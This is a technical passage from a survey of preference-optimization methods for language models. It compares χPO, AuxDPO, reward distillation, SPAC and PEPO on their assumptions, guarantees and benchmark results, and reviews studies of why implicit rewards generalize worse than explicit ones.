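To turn this into a loss on the policy, one has to write the reward in terms of its best policy. Let z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and suppose the penalty is β times the reference policy's average of some convex function f(z). Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier λ(x) that keeps the probabilities summing to one, gives

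$$r(x,y)=\beta f'(z)+\lambda(x)$$

for every response with positive probability. The KL divergence has f(z) = z log z, which leads back to the usual implicit reward.

The χ² divergence has f(z) = ½(z − 1)² and f′(z) = z − 1, which is finite at z = 0. The optimal policy can therefore give some responses zero probability, and the formula fails for those responses. In the example with three responses and β = 0.5, the formula would give c a probability of −3.5%. The optimal policy instead gives c zero probability, and would do so for any lower r(c), so the policy no longer determines the reward.

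Huang and colleagues solve this by adding the KL divergence back. The mixed penalty has f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z, so its derivative is

$$h(z)=z+\log z.$$

Since h(z) falls without limit as z approaches zero, the optimum gives positive probability to every response the reference can produce. Substituting βh(z) for the reward in the Bradley-Terry model gives the χPO loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\chi\rm PO}(\pi)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\sigma\left(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\left[\beta h\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_i^+\mid x_i)}\right)-\beta h\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right)\right]\right).$$

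Here true rewards lie between 0 and R, and clipping limits the gap to the range from −2R to 2R. The KL term can have any positive weight up to 1 without changing the guarantee, because it only keeps probabilities positive.

When a response becomes less likely than under the reference, the logarithm dominates h and χPO behaves much like DPO. When a response becomes much more likely, the linear term dominates. A reward between 0 and R can then raise a probability by a factor of at most 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) under the KL penalty alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11 instead of about 22,000. The response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴, which could reach 69% under the KL penalty alone, can now reach at most 0.11%.

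### The two assumptions and the guarantee

The theorem assumes realizability only for the true reward, r*. The policy class must contain the policy that is optimal for r* under the mixed penalty, instead of the KL-optimal one.

The second assumption is that implicit rewards are bounded. For every policy in the class, every prompt and every two responses y and y′,

$$\left|\beta h\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right)-\beta h\!\left(\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right|\le V_{\max}.$$

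Both assumptions hold, with V_max ≤ 2R, if the policy class consists of the mixed-penalty optimal policies for a class of rewards between 0 and R that includes r*. The reward class can have any shape.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy π̂ satisfies the following bound for all comparison policies π at once, up to a constant factor:

$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V_{\max}e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^\pi\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}+\beta C^\pi+\frac{V_{\max}^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta N}.$$

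The bound includes only the comparison policy's coverage, so this is single-policy concentrability. Tuning β for a particular comparison policy reduces the bound to its first term. Setting β in proportion to 1/√N avoids this tuning, but the bound then grows with C^π instead of its square root. When the policy class comes from a reward class, some β achieves the better rate for all comparison policies at once, but Huang and colleagues do not know how to find it from data.

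The bound on implicit rewards is the harder assumption for language models to satisfy. If V_max = 2 and β = 0.1, no policy in the class may multiply any response's probability by more than 21, an average increase of about 3% per token over 100 tokens. A policy that made each of those tokens 10% more likely would multiply the probability by about 13,800, giving an implicit reward near 1,380. Huang and colleagues note that developers can measure V_max and control it, for example by clipping. But clipping the gap inside the loss only removes the incentive to push compared responses further apart, and it does not restrict responses that no one compared.

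χPO also relaxes only one side of the demand that grows with the data. With 60,000 comparisons, β = 1/√N and R = 1, the optimal policy never has to raise a probability by a factor of more than 246, whereas the KL-optimal policy might need a factor of 10¹⁰⁶. Both may still have to lower some probabilities by factors of that enormous size.

### Why pessimism survives without convexity

The proof has no minimum over rewards, so it never exchanges a maximum and a minimum. Let r̂ be the trained policy's implicit reward under the new formula, and let ε² be the mean squared error of its reward gaps on pairs from the reference policy. Because the policy class contains the optimal policy for r*, maximum likelihood makes ε shrink like 1/√N. The proof uses realizability only here.

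Weighting the reference responses by π/π_ref and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then bounds the average error on any policy's responses by ε√C^π. This bound is large for a poorly covered policy, and nothing so far prevents training from choosing one.

The penalty does. Just as every policy is KL-optimal for its own DPO implicit reward, every policy with positive probabilities is optimal for r̂ under the mixed penalty. The trained policy therefore has at least as high a penalized value under r̂ as any comparison policy. The remaining danger is that r̂ overrates the trained policy relative to the reference. After subtracting the χ² penalty, the overestimate is at most

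$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}-\frac\beta2\big(C^{\hat\pi}-1\big)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}+\frac\beta2.$$

The right side does not contain C^π̂, because a penalty linear in the coefficient eventually exceeds an error that grows with its square root. The KL penalty cannot remove C^π̂ in this way, because by Jensen's inequality it is at most β log C^π̂, which grows more slowly than the possible error.

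The construction with r₁ and r₂, on which DPO plus log-likelihood fails, illustrates the difference numerically. If training has fitted the wrong reward, r₂, then on the second prompt, with n = 1,000 and β = 1/√n, the KL-optimal policy gives the worthless response a₂ a probability of 99.99%. The mixed-penalty policy for the same reward gives a₂ a probability of 0.8% and the safe response a₀ 99.2%. Its true expected reward is 0.496, close to the 0.50 of the exact max-min policy.

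### Measurements and a limit

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR summarization with a Pythia model of about 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs, with standard errors.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
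| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, DPO and χPO perform equally well within the error. DPO collapses when β is small, but χPO does not. Comparing them at equal β somewhat favours χPO, because its penalty is stronger for the same β. At their best settings, the two methods differ by less than a point. χPO also lost eight points between the second and fourth epochs at β = 0.05. The experiment therefore supports χPO's robustness to poor settings more than its peak quality. It compared χPO only with DPO, so the results do not show whether χPO beats DPO plus log-likelihood in practice.

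Huang and colleagues need the stronger assumption again when they drop the Bradley-Terry model. Labelers may then prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which no reward function can reproduce. They instead look for a policy that no other policy beats on average in direct comparisons. They prove that single-policy concentrability is not enough for any algorithm to guarantee this, even with only two candidate preference models. Their iterative version of χPO has a guarantee under a stronger coverage condition, but the policy class must contain the best next policy for every current policy in the class and every candidate preference model.

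### AuxDPO: freedom in the reward that the policy lacks

χPO still needs one particular policy to be in the class. Gopalan and colleagues instead aim for the best policy that the class does contain, and they modify DPO so that it can find this policy even when no policy's implicit reward matches r*.

The method relies on the fact that a limited policy cannot respond to every change in the reward. Near the reference policy, with weights θ₀, a reward affects the best choice of weights only through the gradient of expected reward,

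$$g(r)=\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\big].$$

For large β, the best weights in the class are approximately θ₀ + F⁺g(r*)/β, where F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy responds to changes in its weights. Adding a change δ to the reward does not affect these weights if g(δ) = 0. The set of all such δ is the null space of g.

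AuxDPO adds an adjustable δ to the implicit reward and trains it together with the policy:

$$\min_{\theta,\;\delta:\,g(\delta)=0}\;-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+)-r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)+\delta(x_i,y_i^+)-\delta(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

where r_θ is the usual DPO implicit reward. The sum r_θ + δ can match the true reward even if r_θ alone cannot. The constraint ensures that δ absorbs only the part of the reward that has no effect on the policy. After training, one keeps the policy and discards δ.

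In the one-parameter family on which DPO fails, the best, middle and worst responses have implicit rewards −θ, θ and 0. The gradients of their log-probabilities at θ = 0 are −1, 1 and 0, so the constraint forces δ to be equal for the best and middle responses and does not restrict it for the worst. θ alone must therefore account for the true gap of 1 between the best and middle responses, so −2θ = 1 and θ = −0.5.

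Gopalan and colleagues obtained the same value in a simulation with 50 comparisons of the middle and worst responses and five of each other pair. AuxDPO's expected reward was 1.20, compared with 0.90 for DPO and 1.00 for the reference policy. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO improved to 1.17 and AuxDPO stayed at 1.20. Unlike DPO's result, AuxDPO's matching solution does not depend on which pairs labelers compared, provided the data determine all the gaps.

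### The large-β condition

With β = 1, however, the best policy in this family has θ ≈ −1 and an expected reward of 1.42, so AuxDPO moves θ only about half as far as it should. AuxDPO is guaranteed to find the best weights up to a small error if β is large enough, because the policy then stays where the linear approximation is accurate. With β = 10, the best value is θ ≈ −0.053 and AuxDPO gives −0.050, but the expected reward is then only 1.017, compared with 1 for the reference policy. The approximation is most accurate when β is large and training changes the policy little, whereas the max-min theorem requires a small β.

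The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons, so δ has an entry for every possible prompt and response. That is far more entries than the model has weights, which makes the null space large. In practice, with N comparisons, δ has only 2N entries, while the constraint still contains one equation per weight. Training a model with billions of weights on a few hundred thousand comparisons therefore gives many more equations than unknowns. Unless the gradients for different responses are linearly dependent, δ = 0 is the only exact solution, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO.

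For large models, Gopalan and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty on g(δ) within each batch and add a small reward for keeping δ away from zero. Their theorem does not cover this version. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this version also reserved about 81 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

Most of the reported results on language models measure ranking accuracy, which is how often a model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. The next table gives the percentage change in this accuracy relative to the untrained model, first for DPO and then for AuxDPO. The models were trained either on part of the benchmark or on UltraFeedback.

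| Model | MMLU-Pro, same benchmark | MMLU-Pro, UltraFeedback | RewardBench 2, same benchmark | RewardBench 2, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 / 63.3 | 8.2 / 14.3 | 56.0 / 66.7 | 14.3 / 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.6 / 45.8 | 6.3 / 12.5 | 77.2 / 86.4 | 14.1 / 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53.1 / 61.8 | 11.3 / 22.2 | 55.1 / 65.3 | −8.2 / 18.4 |

AuxDPO has the highest ranking accuracy in every cell, but this metric does not capture failures in which probability moves to responses outside the test pair, because a policy can rank two responses correctly while almost never generating either.

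One experiment does check generated answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The experiment tested one model on multiple-choice questions, so it provides little evidence about open-ended writing. The listed training settings omit β, so it is hard to tell whether the large-β theory applies to these runs.

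AuxDPO is also not pessimistic. It corrects the misfit between the policy class and the reward, but its loss does not directly constrain δ or the implicit reward for a response that labelers never compared.

### Distilling an explicit reward

Another option is to train a separate reward model and then fit the policy to it without reinforcement learning. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, do this by regressing the policy's implicit reward gaps on those of the reward model r:

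$$\mathcal L_{\rm distill}(r,\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\big(e(x,y)-e(x,y')\big)^2\Big],\qquad e=r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\rm ref}}.$$

Here y and y′ are the two responses in a training pair, and e is the difference between the explicit and implicit rewards. The pairs need no labels, because the reward model scores them. The scores are finite, so the loss no longer pushes a pair's implicit reward gap towards infinity. The reward model can also be larger than the policy.

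Fisch and colleagues prove that the minimizer is the KL-optimal policy for r if the training pairs cover all responses and the minimization runs over all policies. For a limited class, the corresponding condition is that it contains the KL-optimal policy of the reward model. This condition concerns only one reward, but making the reward explicit does not remove it.

If the assumption doesn't hold, distillation can fail in the same way as DPO. In the one-parameter family, suppose the reward model matches the true reward exactly, and 98% of the pairs used for distillation compare the middle and worst responses, with 1% for each of the other two pairings. The regression gives θ ≈ 0.91, the same as DPO on such data. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model would reach θ ≈ −1.

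An explicit reward partly solves the problem because developers can choose which pairs to score. If they draw both responses from the reference policy, all three pairs are equally common and the regression gives θ = −0.5. AuxDPO gives the same value because, near the reference policy, this regression solves the same least-squares problem as the step F⁺g(r*)/β.

### Several rewards and the return of convexity

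A single reward model may be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also use a set S of several. Their pessimistic objective is the max-min objective with the reference policy as the baseline and this fixed set in place of the preference loss. The practical loss is

$$\min_{r\in S}\mathcal L_{\rm distill}(r,\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\|\pi)\big].$$

This KL divergence has the opposite direction from the usual penalty. Up to a constant, it equals the average negative log-likelihood, under the policy being trained, of the reference policy's responses, so the log-likelihood term appears again.

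The justification is a theorem that, among the KL-optimal policies for the rewards in S, the max-min policy is the one with the smallest KL(π_ref‖π). That policy solves the reversed, min-max problem, which need not have the same solution when S is a finite list. Suppose there are two responses, a uniform reference policy, β = 1, and two rewards that assign the responses 1 and 0, or 0 and 1. The max-min policy is the reference policy, with a worst-case value of 0. The theorem instead selects from the two KL-optimal policies, which each give one response 73% and the other 27%. Each has a value of −0.34 under the less favourable reward.

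The theorem therefore needs a condition such as convexity, just as DPO plus log-likelihood does. The problem is milder with a single reward model, where Fisch and colleagues show that the soft penalty acts as if S contained every reward whose gaps are close to the model's in mean squared error. This larger set is convex, but it includes rewards that no one trained, and a policy class would have to contain the KL-optimal policy for every reward in the set. With several reward models, the set is a union of such regions and is generally not convex.

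Keeping the reward models helps more with the reverse inclusion, which requires every policy to correspond to an admissible reward. The distillation loss pulls the policy's implicit reward towards one of the reward models, at least on the pairs used for training. Fisch and colleagues also propose adding the KL term to DPO without any reward model. This version is DPO plus log-likelihood with the reference policy as the baseline, and it has the same requirements.

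In their main experiment, Fisch and colleagues simulated preference data in which summary length was a misleading signal. An oracle reward model relabeled TL;DR summaries, and the researchers then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They trained an ensemble of five reward models on subsets with different length preferences. They report results similar to those of earlier methods on unbiased data and significantly better than those of DPO on biased data. The oracle supplied both the labels and the final scores, and the reward models and policies started from the same small language model, PaLM 2-XS. The explicit reward class could therefore probably represent the true reward well, which is not guaranteed with real human preferences.

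### An adversarial critic

Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, solve the max-min problem by alternating between the two sides. Their method, SPAC, has a theoretical version with an explicit reward class 𝓡. In round t, the critic chooses the reward f_t that minimizes

$$G(\pi_t,f)=\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_t,\;y^0\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[f(x,y)-f(x,y^0)\big]+\lambda\mathcal L_D(f).$$

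The policy then shifts towards responses with high f_t, with a step size set by τ:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{f_t(x,y)/\tau}.$$

After T rounds, the output π̄ picks one of the policies π₁, …, π_T at random for each response.

This order of play avoids the exchange of maximum and minimum. G is linear in the policy, and the critic responds to each policy in turn, so for any comparison policy π,

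$$\min_{f}G(\bar\pi,f)\;\ge\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^TG(\pi_t,f_t)\;\ge\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^TG(\pi,f_t)-\rho_T\;\ge\;\min_fG(\pi,f)-\rho_T.$$

The term ρ_T is the average regret, which measures how far the sequence of policies falls short of π against the critic's choices. With the exponential update, it shrinks like 1/√T. These inequalities hold even if the reward class is not convex. In the example with two mirror-image rewards, the critic keeps choosing the reward that makes the policy's favoured response worthless, so the policy swings back and forth while its average stays near the correct 50%.

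Ji and colleagues assume that the reward class contains r* and that all its rewards lie between −R and R. If the data also cover the optimal policy, the loss in true expected reward is, with high probability, at most of order

$$(C\kappa+R)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}+R\sqrt{\frac{c_{\rm KL}}{T}}.$$

C is again a single-policy coverage coefficient, and c_KL is the divergence of the optimal policy from the initial one. The factor κ, the reciprocal of the smallest slope of σ between −R and R, is about 5 for R = 1 and 22 for R = 3.

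The explicit version makes a strong assumption about the policy class. After t rounds, the policy is the initial policy multiplied by exp((f₁ + … + f_t)/τ) and normalized. This is the KL-optimal policy for the average of the critic's rewards, with β = τ/t. The policy class must contain this policy even if the average reward is outside the reward class. For a neural network, this is a stronger requirement than realizability for every reward in the reward class. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot compute the exponential update exactly for language models.

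The practical version again substitutes the log-ratio, writing the critic's reward as τ log(π/π_t) up to a shift and searching over policies. The update then holds automatically, because the new policy defines the reward. The theorem now requires r* to be among the rewards that the class can express relative to π_t, and π_t changes every round. The policy class must therefore contain the policy proportional to π_t·exp(r*/τ) for each π_t that training reaches. This condition involves only the true reward, not the other candidate rewards, but it must hold from many starting policies and is stronger than the condition for χPO. The implicit rewards must also stay within the limit R in every round.

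In their experiments, Ji and colleagues ran three rounds on UltraFeedback with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using about 20,000 prompts per round. The experiments depart from the theory in several ways. They set λ = 1, although it grows like √N in the theorem, and smoothed the critic's term with a log-sigmoid to keep training stable. They also evaluated the policy from each round separately instead of the random mixture.

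On the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the average score rose from 60.10 before preference training to 64.47 after the third round. DPO reached 61.95, and SPIN, an iterative method that imitates the chosen responses, reached 62.68 in its best round. Each figure comes from a single random seed. The tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, and do not show whether the critic's reward gave a lower estimate of the policy's value.

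### An ensemble of policies

PEPO (February 2026) trains several policies on separate parts of the comparison data and takes the minimum of their implicit rewards. Where the data determine the reward, the policies should agree and the minimum changes little. Where data are scarce, their implicit rewards may differ widely, which makes the minimum more pessimistic. The KL-optimal policy for this minimum reward is proportional to the smallest of the policies' suitably rescaled probabilities. Because it combines several models, no single network has to represent it.

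PEPO's guarantee is tabular. A tabular class contains every policy, so policy-class realizability holds automatically, but the guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

The one-parameter family shows why the extension matters. If each policy trains on its own large share of comparisons, 98% of them between the middle and worst responses, every policy ends near θ = 0.91. The policies agree closely and all overrate the middle response, so the minimum over their rewards overrates it too. Checking for disagreement between policies can detect a shortage of data, but not an error they all share because of their architecture.

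### Assumptions by method

The table lists what each method's justification requires of the policy class. For methods with proofs over all policies, it gives the condition a limited class would have to meet.

| Method | Policies the class must contain | Other main conditions | Convex rewards needed? | Pessimistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO plus log-likelihood | KL-optimal policies for every candidate reward, and no others | Bounded rewards | Yes, or a similar condition | Yes |
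| χPO | The mixed-penalty optimum for the true reward | Bounded implicit rewards for every policy | No | Yes |
| AuxDPO | No particular optimum; it seeks the best policy in the class | Large β, unlimited comparisons | No | No |
| Distillation, one reward model | The KL-optimal policy for that reward model | Training pairs that cover all responses | No | No |
| Pessimistic distillation, several reward models | KL-optimal policies for each reward in the set | A set that includes a good approximation of the true reward | Yes, or a similar condition | Yes |
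| SPAC, explicit rewards | KL-optimal policies for averages of the critic's rewards | True reward in a bounded reward class | No | Yes |
| SPAC, implicit rewards | In each round, the current policy reweighted by the true reward | Bounded implicit rewards in each round | No | Yes |
| PEPO | All policies | Tabular policy class | No | Yes |

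## Measured gaps between implicit and explicit rewards

In language models, explicit rewards often rank answers more accurately than implicit ones, but not always. An implicit reward may do worse because the network can't represent the right policy (capacity), the data doesn't include the relevant responses (coverage), training stops short of the best weights (optimization), or the network generalizes incorrectly to new responses (generalization). Only a lack of capacity is a direct failure of policy-class realizability, so a gap alone doesn't show that the right policy is missing from the policy class.

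### Accuracy on new responses

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and explicit rewards from the same language models, using the same comparisons and preference loss. Their explicit reward is a linear function of the model's internal representation of the prompt and response. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and measured each reward's ranking accuracy on pairs not used in training.

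The training data came from either UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, or RewardMATH, a set of math problems. The tests changed either the wording or the subject. For models trained on chat, the wording tests used responses that GPT-4.1 had reworded or translated into French or Spanish, and the subject tests used math and code. For models trained on math, the wording tests used another math benchmark, and the subject tests used chat and code. The table gives averages over models and test sets.

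| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Different wording or language | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Different subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Different subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

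After chat training, the explicit reward was about 11 points more accurate on new chat examples, but the implicit reward was about 10 points more accurate on math and code. After math training, the implicit reward's accuracy fell almost to chance when the wording changed, while the explicit reward stayed nearly perfect. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards sometimes do better on a new subject.

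A smaller experiment shows the effect of wording more clearly. The prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had made the implicit reward higher for the paraphrased disagreements.

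### Why wording matters

Razin and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified case. Let every response be a single token, and let training change only the model's last layer. That layer has a weight vector u_v for each token v and scores the token by u_v·h(x), where h(x) is the internal representation of the prompt. The normalizer cancels in the difference between two log-probabilities, so the implicit reward gap is

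$$\beta\,\big[(u_{y^+}-u_{y^-})-(u^{0}_{y^+}-u^{0}_{y^-})\big]\cdot h(x),$$

where u⁰ denotes the weights before training. The preference loss contains only the vectors of the tokens that labelers compared. Gradient descent therefore never moves the vector of any other token, and the implicit reward gap between two such tokens stays at zero however long training runs.

An explicit reward has one weight vector for all responses. If the model represents "yes" and "sure" similarly, an update that raises the reward of "yes" also raises that of "sure". In this theorem, both kinds of reward fit the training data perfectly, so the failure comes from poor generalization rather than limited capacity.

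In longer responses, an update can also lower the implicit reward of a good paraphrase, because raising the probability of one wording lowers the probability of others that fit the same context.

The theorem does not cover the log-likelihood term, but the same calculation applies. One gradient step on −log π(y⁰|x) lowers the score of every other token on that prompt in proportion to the token's current probability. Among tokens that labelers never compared, the term therefore lowers the scores of the most probable ones most, whether they are good or bad responses.

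### Generating and verifying

Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward can recognize correct answers without its policy learning to produce them. This counters a common explanation for the accuracy gap, which is that the policy behind an implicit reward must learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them, and producing them is often harder. To score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ, a policy only has to raise the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). Suppose the reference policy answers correctly with probability 10⁻¹², β = 0.1 and δ = 1. The factor is then about 22,000, so the policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while answering correctly only about once in 45 million attempts.

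An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit each point once and return to the start, confirmed this. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0%, but the policy behind the implicit reward generated no valid cycles.

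Razin and colleagues also tested two other explanations for the gap, and neither accounted for it. The first was that an implicit reward depends on the model's representations of unfinished responses, which might make it less accurate, so they trained explicit rewards on the representations of all intermediate tokens. The second was that an implicit reward subtracts the log-probability under the reference policy, so they trained implicit rewards without a reference policy.

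The study measures accuracy on pairs and does not test the policies that would result from optimizing each reward. With each reward scaled by its standard deviation, the explicit reward separated responses more than the implicit reward did, with average gaps of 1.01 and 0.81 on new chat examples. This difference could affect optimization, because earlier work by the same lead author shows that reinforcement learning makes slow progress when a reward barely separates responses.

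### Earlier comparisons

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, their first results suggested that it generalized about as well as reinforcement learning with an explicit reward, but they called for a fuller study. Lin, Seto and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), using two Gemma models and Mistral-7B. They trained each reward on one of three preference datasets and tested it on new examples from that dataset and on five other datasets.

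The explicit reward was more accurate in only 52% of experiments on new examples from the training dataset, but in over 90% on the other datasets. The reported accuracy drop for the implicit reward averaged 3% and reached a maximum of 7%. To separate the causes, one test changed only the prompts and another changed only the responses. The explicit reward did better in both.

Lin and colleagues found parity on familiar data, which conflicts with the 11-point gap that Razin and colleagues found on UltraFeedback. The two studies used different models. Lin and colleagues also trained their explicit rewards for one epoch and DPO for two, at different learning rates, so their comparison does not hold optimization fixed. Their results on other datasets agree better with the later study, because those datasets cover chat, web questions and summaries, not math or code, where the implicit reward did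 well in the later study.

Lin and colleagues also tested how the choice of reward affects the trained policy. They started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with DPO, generated new responses, ranked them with one of the two rewards and ran DPO again on the ranked responses. After two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one. The prompts and responses in these rounds were new to both rewards, so this experiment mainly concerns generalization.

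### Why a separate reward model can improve the policy

A reward model trained on a set of comparisons cannot contain more information about labelers than the comparisons themselves. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) proves that a separate reward model makes no difference to the trained policy under three idealized assumptions: the explicit reward class contains exactly the rewards that policies can express, training finds the exact optimum, and the policy class contains the policy that minimizes the DPO loss over all policies.

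The proof starts from the fact that DPO and reward-model training minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same reward. Reinforcement learning then picks the policy in the class with the smallest divergence from the KL-optimal policy for that reward. DPO finds that optimal policy, which belongs to the class, so the smallest divergence is zero and both methods produce the same policy. This holds for any amount of data and any coverage. The theorem concerns only the best-fitting reward, so it does not require realizability for every reward or swapping the maximum and minimum.

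The experiments tried to match these conditions, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries. The researchers trained one policy on the comparisons with ordinary DPO. For the other, they first trained an explicit reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint with one added linear layer. The policy then generated 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. Both policies used the same optimizer and settings, but the one with the separate reward model won more often, with GPT-4o as the judge. The gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the number of human comparisons changed.

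At least one of the theorem's conditions must therefore fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues checked several possible causes:

- **A weak KL penalty.** Both policies used the same form of regularization, and adding a KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, had not closed the gap in earlier work.
- **Harder optimization.** If extra samples simply made training easier, more of them should help further. Nearly tripling the set of prompts barely changed the win rate.
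- **More varied training data.** The researchers replaced the human comparisons with pairs from a single policy, labeled by GPT-4o. Another round of training with an explicit reward still improved the DPO policy.
- **Better generalization.** The explicit reward did predict new comparisons better than an implicit reward without a reference policy, which in turn did better than DPO's implicit reward. Choosing the best of many generated summaries produced the same order. But the explicit reward was already better on data like its training data, so generalization to unfamiliar responses could not be the whole explanation.

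Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that rewards are often simpler than the policies that maximize them. In a maze, checking a finished path only requires seeing whether it avoids the walls and reaches the goal, whereas a policy has to know the best direction at every junction. Similarly, a reward model scores a finished summary, while a language model has to choose each word according to how well the summary could still end. In their notation, with β = 1 and no reference policy, its score for a next token a after a partial response s must equal, up to a shift,

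$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\ \text{continuing}\ (s,a)} e^{r(y)}.$$

The sum runs over every possible completion, so a simple r can require a complicated Q, and learning an implicit reward means learning Q. If training finds simple functions from fewer examples, it will find a good explicit reward first, and reinforcement learning then needs to search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

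If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when the policy is as easy to learn as the reward. One test used two-word summaries, which need little planning, and the separate reward model improved the win rate by about 1% at most. The other test scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written reference summary. A policy that knew the reference could copy it, so verifying is no easier than generating. The separate reward model gave no improvement in this test. However, a reward model that cannot see the reference summaries would also struggle to learn this score, so the result may partly reflect an inaccurate reward model.

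Swamy and colleagues attribute the implicit reward's lower accuracy to the difficulty of learning a generator, but in the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment the implicit reward model verified solutions almost perfectly without generating any correct ones. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may still explain why the trained *policies* differ. They also mention a construction by Shi and colleagues in which explicit rewards need fewer comparisons, but it relies on unusual reward models and an estimation method designed for one particular true reward.

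These measurements do not separate capacity from generalization. Starting from the same network and adding one layer gives the two rewards nearly the same number of parameters, but does not guarantee that they can express the same functions. The explicit reward may be able to represent a function that the implicit reward cannot, or both may be able to represent it but only one learns it from the available data.

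### An objection to the shared penalty

*Explicit Preference Optimization* argues theoretically against losses based on implicit rewards. Suppose the reference policy is already ideal for some prompts and poor for others. The paper proves, under mild conditions, that DPO and a broad family of related losses cannot improve the policy on the poor prompts without making it worse on the ideal ones. These losses apply the same regularization to every prompt, and with almost any data, moving the policy away from the reference can lower the loss further.

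For example, suppose labelers prefer a to b 73% of the time and the reference policy already gives a 73% and b 27%. The reward gap is 1, so with β = 1 the DPO solution multiplies the odds of a by e, which raises its probability to 88%. This change improves the policy if the aim is a high expected reward, but makes it worse if the ideal policy reproduces the labelers' proportions.

Two-stage training with an accurate explicit reward and the same KL penalty would also give a 88%, because the closed form is the same. The effect in this example therefore comes from the KL-penalized objective, and replacing an implicit reward with an explicit one would not remove it. The paper's alternative, EXPO, drops the closed form and optimizes preferences directly. The paper reports higher win rates for EXPO than for DPO-based methods, but this comparison is between loss functions and does not isolate the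 effect of an explicit reward.

### Benchmark scores for the max-min loss

Liu and colleagues tested RPO, their method that adds a log-likelihood term to DPO, on two models of about 7 billion parameters. One was based on Mistral and trained on UltraFeedback, and the other was based on Gemma and trained on a mixture of public preference datasets. GPT-4 compared RPO's and DPO's answers to held-out prompts, giving 150 usable judgments for each model. RPO beat DPO 56% of the time with Mistral and 54% with Gemma. With 150 judgments, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from 50%. Pooling them gives 55% of 300, which is still less than two standard errors above 50%.

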